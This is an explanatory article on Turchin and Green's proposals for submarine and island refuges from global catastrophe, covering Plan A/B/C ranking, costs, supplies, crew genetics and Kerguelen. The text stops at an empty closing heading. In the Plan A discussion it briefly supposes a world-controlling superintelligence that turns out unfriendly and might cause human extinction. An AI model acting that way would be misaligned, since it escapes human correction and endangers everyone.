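# Turchin and Green on submarines and islands as refuges from global catastrophe

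## What did Turchin and Green propose, and why call it Plan B?

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place meant to keep a group of people alive through a disaster that kills nearly everyone else, so that they can help rebuild afterwards. The disaster might be an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Unlike a civil-defence shelter, which is meant to save as many people as possible, a refuge is meant to save enough to prevent human extinction, and a hundred or so might do.

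Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green wrote two papers on refuges from global catastrophe, one about submarines and one about islands. Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, writes about extinction risks and life extension and draws large charts, or roadmaps, of both fields. Green, of Santa Clara University, writes about the ethics of emerging technologies.

Turchin and Green published *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* in April 2017, in volume 89 of the journal *Futures*. They argue that navies already own the best refuges. A nuclear submarine makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water and can hide for months, and with modest changes it could carry people able to restart a civilisation. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* appeared online in 2018 and then in 2019 in volume 21, issue 1 of *Foresight*, a special issue on existential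 risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss). In it, they argue that the Earth has so many islands, in such varied conditions, that one of them may well escape a catastrophe that ruins the continents. They recommend preparing a few remote islands, ideally with a bunker and a submarine base.

Turchin and Green do not present refuges as the first choice in either paper. In the submarine paper, they write that building refuges is "only 'Plan B'" and that eliminating a risk is better than trying to survive it.

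### Earlier arguments for refuges

The economist Robin Hanson put the case for refuges in mathematical form in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). The severity of wars, earthquakes and plagues roughly follows a power law, in which the chance of an event more severe than s is k × s^(−α). Here k is a constant, and a small α means that rare, enormous events cause most of the deaths. For war deaths, α is about 0.41. Nobody has data on events that kill most of humanity, so Hanson tried two ways of extending the curve.

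If everyone is about equally vulnerable, an event either leaves a large population or kills everybody. Hanson's numbers then give roughly one chance in a thousand of extinction each year, and a refuge is pointless because almost no event leaves only a few survivors. If people instead differ greatly in their resistance, through distance, health or stockpiles, more severe events bring deaths closer to the whole population but rarely kill everyone. Hanson expresses this as 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where S is the severity of the event, T the world's population and D the number who die. The yearly chance of an event that kills everyone then drops below one in three million, but the chance of one that leaves fewer than a hundred people is one in 500,000, at least six times as high. Hanson assumed that humanity needs about a hundred survivors living close together, so a refuge could determine whether humanity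 survives an event that leaves some people alive, but fewer than that. Building one also adds to the variation in resistance that his argument depends on.

Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, took the idea of refuges from engineering. When engineers cannot foresee every failure, they add safety barriers that are independent of each other and can each stop a disaster alone. Jebari proposed underground refuges as such a barrier against extinction, each with about 150 residents of fertile age, a nuclear reactor and supplies for decades. People would live there at all times, in rotation, because anyone who fled inside after a pandemic began might bring the infection along. He based his rough cost estimate on the US Navy's Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people, runs on a reactor and cost 2 billion dollars. Turchin and Green proposed using submarines themselves as refuges.

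In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead counts Jason Matheny, who wrote on extinction risk in 2007, with Hanson and Jebari among those who recommended refuges. Beckstead doubts that many catastrophes are of the right size for a refuge to matter, but he acknowledges the ethical appeal, since the cost per future generation allowed to exist might be very good even though the cost per life saved is unimpressive. There was no such literature on submarines. Turchin and Green open by quoting Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, who wrote in 2015 that aquatic refuge design "has received virtually no attention".

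### Surface independence and the two phases

Turchin and Green judge a refuge by its surface independence, a standard they take from the same three researchers. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, define it as complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Isolation keeps out both the catastrophe and other survivors, who may be desperate, armed or infected. Refuges underground, under water or in space could all achieve it. Turchin and Green use the term more loosely, to mean the ability to run for a long time without air, food, power or help from the surface. They measure it by how long a refuge can last, which is three to four months for a submarine now in service and decades for vessels that nobody has built.

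Turchin and Green concede that an island is not fully isolated, since ships and aircraft can reach it and its people breathe the same air as everyone else. But they argue that in certain catastrophes, a very remote island with an underground or underwater shelter could protect people better than a surface-independent bunker on the mainland.

Turchin and Green want both kinds of refuge because many catastrophes have two phases. The impact phase is the short, violent start, such as the blast, the wave or the peak of the pandemic. The contamination phase is the long period afterwards when the surface stays dangerous. A strong hull helps in the impact phase but may be of little use later, when survivors need decontamination equipment or the means to wait for years. So a submarine would carry people through the start, and an island would give them somewhere to dock, farm and rebuild. The scheme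 is poorly suited to a slow biological weapon, however. Turchin and Green allow for a stage of "secret contamination", in which a pathogen similar to AIDS spreads before anyone notices it. A crew could then bring the infection aboard before it had any reason to dive.

### Turchin's roadmaps

Turchin came to the idea of submarine refuges through his charts. In 2015 he compiled a plan of action against human extinction. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) writes that he considered about a hundred ideas for the plan and took 21 from the public, through the discussion forum LessWrong and other social networks.

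In 2016 he expanded one part of that plan into a map of shelters. He sorted them by their distance from an ordinary city home and by whether they already exist, could be built with current technology, or must wait for advances such as nanotechnology. His favourite was the "Yellow submarine", a retired nuclear submarine refitted as a Noah's ark. He also said submarines would work better in the impact phase and remote islands in the contamination phase, ideas the two later papers develop.

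Much of the map, though, consists of reasons for doubt. Nearly every feature that strengthens a refuge weakens it somewhere else.

| Choice | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One large shelter | Enough people and machinery to keep complex technology going | High cost, a known location that an enemy can target, more danger of internal conflict |
| Many small shelters | Some probably survive through luck of location | Weaker walls, shorter supplies, too few people in any one place |
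| A design for every threat | Some protection against the unforeseen | Not enough protection against any particular threat |
| A design for one threat | Strong protection against that threat | No help when several disasters combine |
| A deep bunker | Thick shielding | Rock warms by about 25°C per kilometre, so the bunker needs cooling |
| An old Cold War bunker | Low cost | Little defence against new technologies |

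A submarine avoids some of these trade-offs because it can hide and move, and cold water carries off its heat. But it is still small, which limits its food supply and the number of people it can hold. Turchin judged in 2016 that refuges have only marginal value and should not be the main effort, although it would be rational for humanity to spend part of its budget on them.

### Plans A, B and C

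In the 2018 paper, Turchin borrows the terms Plan A and Plan B from nuclear safety engineering, where a backup takes over when the main safeguard fails. He ranks plans by how close they come to the cause of the problem.

Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Turchin's main routes are international control by something like a much stronger United Nations, decentralised monitoring by citizens, and a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than humans and protects them. He also lists a totalitarian world government, though he says he does not advocate it. He thinks all these routes lead to much the same result, global surveillance that uses some form of AI.

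Plan B is to survive a catastrophe that prevention failed to stop, and it has three parts. The first is resilience, which means larger stockpiles, better medicine and a population spread over more kinds of habitat. The second is escape to colonies in space. The third is hiding in refuges on Earth, of which Turchin ranks old nuclear submarines the best.

Plan C is for the case where nobody survives. People would leave information about humanity on engraved metal disks under the surface near the Moon's poles, together with frozen DNA and beacons built to last tens of millions of years. A later civilisation might use the records to revive humans. Turchin ranks two groups of ideas below Plan C. Plan D consists of improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help, and the "bad plans", such as depopulation, would themselves cause a catastrophe.

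He wants people to prepare all the good plans at once and use them one at a time. A refuge takes years to fund, build and crew, so it would be too late to start once prevention has failed. Preparing the plans in parallel also suits a world without a central authority, since a navy, a company and a group of AI researchers can each work on a different one.

However, Plan B is possible only if Plan A's failure leaves someone alive to carry it out, and some versions of Plan A allow only one attempt. Turchin's example is a superintelligence with power over the whole world. He writes that if it turned out badly, it would prevent any other AI from appearing and might cause human extinction.

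### What the odds mean

Turchin gives Plan A a 10 per cent chance of success, Plan B 1 per cent and Plan C less than 0.01 per cent. Each figure is the chance that the plan would prevent a global catastrophe if people carried out that plan alone and the catastrophe were certain without any plan. For Plan B, "prevent" is used loosely to mean preventing extinction, since survivors in a refuge would not have stopped the disaster itself. The 1 per cent is therefore not the chance that a submarine crew would live through a nuclear war, and it does not measure how likely anyone is to build the refuges.

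Turchin offers the figures as his own estimates, without a model, data or calculation, and he warns in the same part of the paper that probability is an awkward notion for unprecedented, one-time events. He also kept the same numbers when he changed what they covered. In 2015 he gave 10 per cent to each of three separate routes within Plan A; by 2018 the same 10 per cent covered "some version" of the whole plan. In 2015 Plan B meant shelters alone and stood at 1 per cent, while resilience and space colonies belonged to Plan A with 1 per cent each. He later moved both into Plan B but left it at 1 per cent. The figures are useful for little more than a ranking, with prevention well ahead of survival and survival far ahead of messages to successors.

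Even so, Turchin thinks Plan B may sometimes be better value. He judges a plan by how much it changes the total probability of catastrophe per dollar. He estimates that Plan B is a tenth as likely to succeed as Plan A, so it is better value if it costs less than a tenth as much. He doesn't estimate Plan A's cost, so we can't tell whether Plan B meets that condition.

Turchin's other argument is that refuges carry less risk of harmful side effects. A world government could turn into a reckless dictatorship, and an attempt at friendly AI could produce an unfriendly one, whereas a few refuges at sea would probably harm nobody. This is a fair point, but the percentages can't reflect it, because they assume that catastrophe is certain without a plan, so no plan could make it more likely. Comparing side effects requires some chance of avoiding catastrophe without a plan, and Turchin gives no odds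 for that.

### The harms on Turchin's own list

In 2018 Turchin wrote that using submarines as refuges poses no additional risk. His 2016 map, however, includes several ways in which shelters could make a catastrophe more likely.

One problem is false security. People who believe a shelter will save them, or save humanity, may take greater risks, which economists call moral hazard. Turchin offers no evidence of how strong the effect would be. With submarines, the effect is probably weak for the public, who will not be aboard, and stronger for any leader who expects a place on board.

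A doomsday blackmailer who expects to survive in a bunker could threaten to destroy everyone outside it, or actually try to. Turchin and Green reply that anyone can dig a bunker, while only large states and international bodies could run a refuge submarine. This addresses the threat from terrorists, but is less reassuring about governments, which own the nuclear weapons. They also admit that some dictators or billionaires might want such a submarine for themselves.

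A strong bunker could also provoke the attack it guards against, a worry Turchin credits to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. A rival may take one side's apparent readiness to survive a war as a sign that it is prepared to start one. Turchin and Green's design partly addresses this risk. They would remove the submarine's weapons, paint it yellow, draw its crew from rival powers and perhaps sail it under the United Nations flag.

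Turchin's map includes the objection that money for large bunkers could make a difference in AI safety and biosafety instead, and Turchin and Green repeat it in both papers. Public attention is scarce too. They say someone should compare refuges carefully with asteroid defence and friendly AI, but they do not make the comparison. To save money, they would use existing facilities on islands and perhaps sell places to the rich, though they note that an owner who flew in with his family during a pandemic could infect the crew. At sea, they reject the grandest designs as too expensive and too slow, and favour small changes to submarines that navies already run: more women in the crew, seeds, books and some survival equipment. These changes would cost somewhere between 1 and 100 million dollars.

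## Could a nuclear submarine carry enough people and supplies to restart civilisation?

A nuclear submarine can hide and move, and it already has much of what a refuge needs. An Ohio-class submarine's reactor runs for 15 to 20 years on one load of fuel. It powers equipment that splits water to make oxygen and desalinates seawater for drinking. The sea cools the reactor, whereas a reactor on land needs a cooling system that is hard to run without help from the surface.

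Turchin and Green's main example is the US Navy's Ohio class of submarines, which are built to carry nuclear ballistic missiles and stay hidden for months.

Turchin and Green argue that submarines can go deeper than bunkers, since rock a kilometre down may be at 40°C or more, whereas the ocean is cold even at its deepest. But only a few Russian vessels have this advantage. The titanium-hulled *Komsomolets* could dive to 1,250 metres, while they give about 400 metres for most submarines in service. A better argument is that a bunker can't move, so an enemy can target it and desperate survivors can break in. Bunkers can hold many more people and goods, though, and Turchin and Green want both kinds of refuge.

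Turchin and Green estimate that the price of refuges in space would start above $1 trillion, compared with $100–300 billion for the most elaborate submarines. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, they call refitted submarines "one of the most cost-effective solutions", but they give no price for a bunker, so they have shown this only in comparison with space.

### The eight stages

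The submarine paper sets out eight stages, with estimates that Turchin and Green call preliminary.

| Stage | People | Time without the surface | Price | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military submarines as they are | About 1,000 | 3–4 months | Nothing | Now (2017) |
| 2. Military submarines with refuge as a second mission | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million | 2020 |
| 3. One old submarine refitted as a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion | 2025 |
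| 4. One new refuge submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 2030 |
| 5. One very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion | 2040 |
| 6. A fleet of about 10 refuge submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion | 2040 |
| 7. The same fleet, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion | 2040–2050 |
| 8. Future high-tech submarines | Frozen embryos | Hundreds of years | None given | After 2050 |

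The second stage covers the small changes that Turchin and Green favour, such as carrying seeds and assigning more women to existing patrols. They estimate that if women made up half the crew on most of the world's nuclear submarines, there would be 20 to 60 refuges at sea.

The third stage is the "Yellow submarine", whose weapons would be replaced with food and seeds. It might send out a constant acoustic signal to mark it as peaceful, and the crew could switch the signal off if hiding became safer.

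From the fourth stage on, shipyards would have to build something new. The purpose-built refuge would have a titanium hull that could dive to a kilometre or more, a second reactor and room to grow food. The ark would be about 20 times the size of the largest Russian submarines and carry animals as well as people. Port islands would add docks, stores and fertile ground. The last stage would rely on robots and perhaps artificial wombs.

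Several of Turchin and Green's prices conflict. The ark costs $20 billion in the table and as much as $100 billion in the text. They price a new refuge submarine with a titanium hull and a second reactor at $2 billion, but quote $6 billion for a boat of the Navy's successor to the Ohio class, the Columbia class, which has neither. Their proposed fleet of ten works out at $10 billion a boat, five times their price for building one.

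Recent submarine prices are closer to the higher figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) lists the first three Columbia-class boats at $16.1 billion, $10.7 billion and $10.5 billion. Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* that in July 2026 the Navy committed $76.6 billion to five Columbia-class boats and nine smaller attack submarines, an average of about $5.5 billion a boat even with the smaller type included.

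The price of the refit has better support, because the Navy has done something similar. It converted four Ohio-class missile boats to carry cruise missiles and special forces (O'Rourke, 2008, *Navy Trident Submarine Conversion (SSGN) Program*). Each conversion took about three years and cost about $1 billion, including new reactor fuel. The estimate for all four had risen from $2.4 billion to $4 billion. Each boat was also expected to cost $44 million a year to run, in 2005 dollars, and Turchin and Green's table omits running costs. The four boats had about 20 years of service left, unlike a retired one.

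### How long the supplies would last

Each Ohio-class boat was built for 24 Trident missiles of 59 tonnes each, so removing them frees 1,416 tonnes for supplies. Turchin and Green allow 5 kg per person per day for food, medicine, clothing, spare parts and other stores. At that rate, a crew of 155 would use 775 kg a day, and the supplies would last 1,827 days, or five years.

Turchin and Green consider 5 kg of supplies per person per day a safe figure and think 2–3 kg might be enough. The lowest figure they mention is 0.6 kg of dry rice, which provides 2,100 kilocalories but not a balanced diet, and leaves no allowance for medicine or spare parts.

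The calculation is based only on weight, and space may run out first. The U.S. Navy lists the Trident as 13.41 metres long and 2.11 metres across. A cylinder of that size holds about 47 cubic metres, and 24 of them hold about 1,125. Stores weighing 1,416 tonnes would fit in that space only if they were a quarter denser than water. Loose rice weighs roughly 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, so the space would hold about 900 tonnes of it.

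| Daily use per person | Years of supplies, by weight (1,416 t) | Years of supplies, by volume (900 t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 kg | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 kg | 41.7 | 26.5 |

These figures are for 155 people. Turchin and Green allow for up to 300 on a refitted boat, who would use 1,416 tonnes of supplies in 2.6 years at 5 kg each a day.

The volume figure is a little low, since the tubes are wider than the missiles and removing other weapons equipment would free more room. Storing supplies in the tubes is also practical, as O'Rourke notes that eight tubes on the converted boats can carry equipment and supplies for special forces. Turchin and Green also suggest caches on the seabed, and they relay the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea of mooring a large underwater base that the submarine would power. The crew might also fish, filter plankton, or grow seaweed and insects.

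By the same calculation, a Columbia-class submarine would carry fewer supplies, although it is larger overall. Its 16 missile tubes would hold 944 tonnes, enough for 3.3 years at 5 kg per person a day.

### Maintenance

Turchin and Green think a submarine could last at most five years without an overhaul in port, because barnacles and seaweed damage the hull, seawater corrodes it and parts break. A medium overhaul every few years deals mainly with corrosion, while a large one replaces many parts and refuels the reactor. Probably neither would be possible after a catastrophe.

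For a crew of 155 using 2.5 kg each a day, the hull would therefore wear out before the food ran out, whether weight or volume limits the supplies, so cutting rations further would gain nothing. Turchin and Green cite no source for the hull's five-year limit, which matters more than any other number in the design, though they thank readers of an online forum for advice on docking and maintenance.

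Turchin and Green suggest some ways to make a refuge submarine last longer. It could stay in one place near its port, which would wear its engines less than patrolling does. In most scenarios it could surface after the worst had passed. It could also carry more spare parts and a 3-D printer for metal parts, and in future remote-controlled drones might repair the hull.

How much this would help is hard to judge, since submarines depend heavily on industry even in peacetime. Peck (2026), in *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*, reports that the US fleet lost those days over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 70 per cent of the critical suppliers for building US submarines are the only source of what they make. A crew cut off from those suppliers would have to rely on whatever it had on board.

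Carbon dioxide is another difficulty. Turchin and Green write that submarines usually remove it with chemicals that cannot be reused, and that years under water would require many tonnes. They do not list these chemicals among the 5 kg of daily stores. They hope for newer methods, such as dissolving the gas in seawater.

Turchin and Green's table gives the refitted submarine an endurance of six months, but their text gives five years, and they do not explain the difference. The six months may be how long it could stay fully submerged, and the five years how long its supplies would last. Either would exceed the longest submerged patrol they know of, which lasted about three months.

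### Are 155 people enough?

Turchin and Green think one submarine crew could be enough to restart civilisation, though this isn't guaranteed. They cite genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. But the Polynesian study used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, so its figure counts only women. The whole group was probably about twice as large, which is close to the size of a submarine crew.

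They also apply the 50/500 rule, a rule of thumb in conservation biology that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. But the 2014 paper they cite for it, by Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook, recommends doubling both numbers.

The ratio of men to women matters as much as the headcount. Geneticists adjust for it with the formula N = 4mf ÷ (m + f), where m and f are the numbers of men and women who have children. N is the size of an evenly mixed population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. In a crew of 155 with 10 women, N is only 37. With 20 women it is 70, and with equal numbers it is 155. An evenly mixed crew would therefore pass even the doubled short-term threshold, but reaching 500 would take at least four. Turchin and Green suggest grouping several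 submarines together.

Adding women may therefore be the most useful change in the second stage. Beckstead had already counted submarines among the world's unintended refuges and asked whether their crews had the right mix of people. Turchin and Green report that the Navy picked 50 enlisted women for the Ohio class in 2016. Each boat has two crews that take turns, so only a few of those women would be on any one boat at sea.

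Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos could supply the missing genetic diversity. They would also let older women have children, so nobody would need to give birth on board. But the freezer would have to keep working for years, and someone would have to know how to perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Even without IVF, Turchin and Green consider the effects of inbreeding "not good but acceptable for human survival". Children of first cousins have birth defects 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as other children, and repeated cousin marriage in Pakistan has doubled infant mortality.

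Recovery would be slow even if all this worked. In the best case, Turchin and Green write, the colony would number several thousand after a century, by which time most of the equipment would be gone, and it would take nearly 300 years to reach a million. To reach either figure from 155 people, the colony would have to grow by about 3 per cent a year. Some countries' populations grew that fast in the late twentieth century, but they had vaccines and imported food. At 1 per cent a year, reaching a million would take nearly nine centuries. Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, expected 100 people to need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth.

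The crew would need to preserve knowledge for descendants who could not yet use most of it. Turchin and Green would send printed books on history, farming and technology, along with seeds, hand tools, fishing nets and rifles. They also suggest practising the whole exercise on an island beforehand.

### Who would serve, and who would pay?

Turchin and Green call people one of the weakest parts of the project. They are somewhat reassured that navies, which select crews carefully and rotate them about every three months, have had no known riots or mass breakdowns on submarines. But those crews expected to go home, whereas after a catastrophe most of the crew's relatives would be dead, nobody would know when the voyage would end, and young men and women would be living in a very small space. Turchin and Green acknowledge this, but reply that any bunker or space station would have the same problem.

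A reader of the preprint doubted that many people would want to live on a submarine as a precaution against catastrophe, or to fund one. Turchin replied that people who wanted to go to Mars could be required to serve a year on a refuge submarine first, which would bring plenty of volunteers. He also suggested recruiting crews as navies do, with prestige and a salary. The first idea would work only if someone had places on Mars to offer. The second is more practical, but it doesn't resolve who would pay for the submarine and its crew.

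Turchin and Green expect $1 billion of public funding to be hard to find. Sentinel, a planned telescope for spotting dangerous asteroids, needed $450 million but attracted only $1–3 million a year. To raise money, they suggest selling places on board and making a reality television show.

### The 1 to 10 per cent estimate

Turchin and Green estimate a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a submarine refuge would secure human survival, depending on the event. They do not base this range on a model.

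In Turchin and Green's survival plan, the crew must wait at sea, survive the impact phase, endure the contamination phase, search for land, come ashore, found a settlement and have children, and keep the population growing for centuries. If these seven steps were independent and equally risky, a 52 per cent chance of success at each would give an overall chance of about 1 per cent, while 72 per cent at each would give about 10 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chances for such steps precisely enough to tell 52 per cent from 72 per cent.

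More boats would help, but by less than if their fates were independent. If they were independent, ten boats with a 5 per cent chance each would have a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The actual chance would be lower because some dangers would affect every boat. Having ten boats protects against a fire or a mutiny on one of them, but not against contamination that lasts longer than the stores each boat carries.

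### The submarines in 2026

The US Navy had 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines in 2017, not the 18 that Turchin and Green counted, because it had already converted the other four. Turchin and Green expected retirements to begin in 2029, but the 14 submarines reach the end of their 42-year lives between 2027 and 2040. The Navy plans to keep up to five of them in service longer in case their replacements are late.

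In April 2026, delivery of the first Columbia-class boat was at risk of slipping beyond 2030, according to *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026). The shipyard has since more than doubled its pace of work. The Navy's top submarine commander has said that the service will not accept a gap in its sea-based deterrent during the changeover to the new class, according to *Submarine Force Commander* (Salem, 2026). The Navy is therefore unlikely to release a missile boat for other uses while that boat can still patrol.

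The USS *Georgia*, one of the converted boats, is already being retired. Commissioned in 1984, it came home for the last time in July 2026, and Ceder (2026) describes the start of its inactivation in *Sailors reminisce, say final goodbye to USS Georgia before retirement*. It is close to what Turchin and Green had in mind, a large submarine without nuclear missiles that has already had one refit, but it has probably used most of its second load of fuel. O'Rourke explains that the Navy does not let a ship with a spent reactor core wait for a new one, so anyone who wanted to refuel the *Georgia* would have had to order the core well before it retired.

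No navy or funder seems to have taken up the project. The Congressional Research Service still describes nuclear deterrence as the only mission of US missile submarines. Turchin and Green planned the second stage for 2020 and the third for 2025, and both dates have passed.

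## Could a remote island shelter people for long enough?

A submarine's crew must eventually come ashore, and Turchin and Green want an island to be ready for them. An island might also serve as a refuge without a submarine. People who already live on one and feed themselves there could outlast some catastrophes by living as they already do, at almost no cost.

Turchin and Green estimate that the Earth has about a million islands, but they think only a few would make suitable refuges. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, off the shipping lanes and preferably without an airport, because air travel spreads disease. It has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, since an empty island would lack infrastructure and a crowded one would be hard to govern and quarantine. It supplies food, fresh water, wood, ores and energy. It has no active volcano but does have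 a mountain about a kilometre high where people could escape a tsunami. Large ships and submarines can use its harbour, the law allows building there, and the inhabitants can defend it.

Several of these requirements conflict. A harbour that a submarine can enter is also open to a ship full of infected people. Turchin and Green note that thousands of ships are at sea at any moment and could carry a disease for months. Strong defences could make the island a military target. Islands near the poles could freeze over if the climate cooled by a few degrees, while many tropical ones lie in the path of hurricanes. Most remote islands also have large bird populations, and migratory birds can bring influenza even if no people arrive.

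### Kerguelen

Turchin and Green rate Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, among the best places for long-term survival. It has no airport and lies about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. The winds that circle Antarctica would slow the arrival of ash or fallout from the north, and constant rain might wash it away. Kerguelen has deep fjords for harbours, ice-free mountains for refuge from tsunamis, and perhaps some volcanic heat. About 45 people lived at its research station, and Turchin and Green expect scientists chosen for long expeditions to cope better than most. They also note the islands' edible plants and 3,000 sheep.

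The sheep had nearly gone before Turchin and Green's paper appeared. In May 2014 about 150 were left, all male, according to *Kerguelen's alien herbivorous mammals are on the way out*, by the secretariat of the international agreement on albatrosses and petrels (ACAP). Sheep, cattle and mouflon have now gone from the French southern islands, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's assessment, *French Austral Lands and Seas* (2025). Reindeer remain, but France is working to control them too, according to the French biodiversity agency (OFB, 2026). Survivors could still hunt rabbits, seals and seabirds, catch fish, and eat the Kerguelen cabbage, which prevents scurvy. That might keep a few dozen people alive for some time. Farming would be much harder. The average summer temperature is 7°C, according to the French Polar Institute, so grain would almost certainly not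 ripen.

The station now has about 60 people in winter and up to 120 in summer, so for much of the year it falls short of Turchin and Green's minimum of 100. People stay for only six months to a year, and a ship brings supplies four times a year, according to TAAF's *Les Terres australes et antarctiques françaises* (2025), a guide by the islands' administration. The ship can't dock, so a helicopter and a barge carry everything ashore, and the fjords are potential harbours at best.

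French colonists have already tried to live on Kerguelen. *Islands of abandoned projects* (Grevsmühl and Monnoir, 2026) traces the attempt to two brothers, René and Henry Bossière, who planned a colony of families supported by sheep farming. They thought sheep would do well because Kerguelen lay at a similar latitude to the Falkland Islands, where sheep had flourished. In 1913 René landed the 1,150 sheep that had survived the voyage, and less than two years later only 200 were left. In 1927 he sent three families from Le Havre. One of the fathers froze to death that December, and the other two men got on very badly. Two sailors died in 1930, probably of beriberi, a vitamin B1 deficiency. The last four inhabitants left in March 1931. In all, several thousand sheep died on Kerguelen and a few dozen were born.

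A flock later survived on one of the smaller islands, so keeping livestock is possible. But the colonists failed even though ships still visited, and none would after a global catastrophe. Turchin and Green also compare Kerguelen with southern Germany based on latitude, which is fair for sunlight but badly misleading for warmth.

Turchin and Green admit that survivors might also be trapped on Kerguelen forever, because it has no large trees for building ships. They suggest bringing tree seeds, fertiliser and windbreaks. The French southern islands have only one native tree, which grows on Amsterdam Island, far to the north-east. In January 2025 a fire there burned about half the island, destroyed the nursery that was raising the trees, and wrecked the base's electrical, water and communications equipment. The staff had to evacuate. A refuge of the same size could lose its essential equipment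 just as easily, and its residents would have nowhere to go.

The law is another obstacle. Turchin and Green warn that many remote islands are nature reserves, but they do not apply the warning to Kerguelen, which France made a reserve in 2006 and UNESCO added to the World Heritage List in 2019. Planting a forest and bringing back sheep would reverse what France is doing there now.

A war could also reach Kerguelen, whose isolation has attracted military planners more than once. German raiders used it as a supply point in the Second World War, and Australia laid 18 magnetic mines in its waters to stop them. In the 1950s French officers planned a large air base there, because it lies halfway between South Africa and Australia, and the government also considered it as a nuclear test site, but France built neither.

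### Bird flu reaches the southern islands

Turchin and Green named bird flu as a danger to island refuges, and a severe strain of the H5N1 virus has since spread through the Southern Ocean. In 2023 it reached South Georgia, which they describe as similar to Kerguelen. It later reached the French southern islands, where more than 50 million seabirds live. Clessin, Briand and colleagues (2025), in *Circumpolar spread of avian influenza H5N1 to southern Indian Ocean islands*, found it on the Crozet Islands in October 2024 and on Kerguelen the following month.

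Researchers compared the genomes of 25 virus samples with others from around the world. The virus had reached Crozet and Kerguelen separately, most likely from South Georgia, about 6,600 kilometres from Kerguelen, rather than from the much closer coast of South Africa. The samples leave a gap of about a year, so the virus may have stopped somewhere on the way. The most likely carriers are scavenging seabirds such as giant petrels, which can fly thousands of kilometres in a week.

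Elephant seals suffered most. By mid-November, more than half the pups had died at most of the beaches the team visited on Crozet's Possession Island, and at one beach only 8 of more than 270 were still alive. In *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV) Associated with Major Southern Elephant Seal*, Bamford, Fenney and colleagues (2025) used drones to count breeding females at South Georgia's three largest colonies before and after the virus arrived. Between 2022 and 2024, the number fell by an average of 47 per cent per beach, and by about 41 per cent across the three beaches combined. Some of the missing females may have skipped a breeding season or gone elsewhere. On Australia's Heard Island, pup mortality averaged 76 per cent in the final surveys of October 2025, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists determine extent of H5 avian influenza bird flu outbreak*.

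H5N1 is mainly a disease of animals, so the outbreak does not show whether Kerguelen's staff would survive a human pandemic. But the virus killed animals that survivors would need for food, and hunting and butchering them would expose people to it. Clessin and colleagues also found mutations that help the virus attach to human-type receptors in laboratory tests. If a future virus spread among both birds and people, birds could carry it to Kerguelen even if no ships came.

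Distance did delay the virus, which took more than a year to get from South Georgia to Kerguelen. Macquarie and Auckland Island, which Turchin and Green compare with Kerguelen, were still free of the virus in late 2025, according to ACAP's *Bird flu confirmed in Southern Elephant Seals on Australia’s sub-Antarctic Heard Island*. So were mainland Australia and New Zealand as of February 2026, according to KSL's *Thousands of baby seals died on two remote sub-Antarctic islands*. This virus reached Kerguelen before either of those places, although both have millions of people and busy airports.

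### Devon Island, New Zealand and the rest

Turchin and Green compare 15 islands or island groups. These seven show the range, with their figures from 2018:

| Island | Population | Airport | Turchin and Green's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerguelen (France) | 45 | No | Could support people for a long time, but hard to leave |
| Devon Island (Canada) | 6, seasonal | No | Could support itself only after development |
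| Pitcairn Islands (UK) | About 50 | No | Inhabited for 200 years, but an earlier population died out |
| Easter Island (Chile) | Thousands | Yes | Supported several thousand people for over 1,000 years |
| Guam (US) | 160,000 | Yes | Few birds and a large military base, but earthquakes and tsunamis |
| New Zealand | 4.7 million | Many | Could organise a quarantine, but has earthquakes and volcanoes |
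| Japan | 126 million | Many | Has kept out epidemics before, but is not remote |

None of the 15 entries clearly meets the population criterion. Ellesmere Island in Canada comes closest, with "near 100" people. The others have either fewer people or thousands. The list omits an obvious candidate, Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic, which has roughly 240 people, farms and no airport. It also has an active volcano, which forced everyone to leave in 1961.

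Devon Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has a small station where crews practise for Mars. Turchin and Green think it might help people survive a short, intense event, partly because it has space suits and is on the opposite side of the Earth from Kerguelen, so a disaster centred on one might spare the other. They also argue that if humanity can't build a self-sustaining base there, it certainly can't build one on Mars. But the station grows no food and closes for most of the year, so at present it would help only six people, and only if the catastrophe happened while it was open.

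New Zealand would have a different role because a large island with universities, farms and an army could preserve technical skills. Turchin and Green fear that survivors on the continents would lose these skills, because they would live by looting what was left of the old civilisation, which would be easier than making things. They estimate that New Zealand alone could maintain roughly mid-twentieth-century technology, and that its people could repopulate the Earth in several centuries. They suggest blocking the runways to keep out a pandemic.

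### Combining island, submarine and bunker

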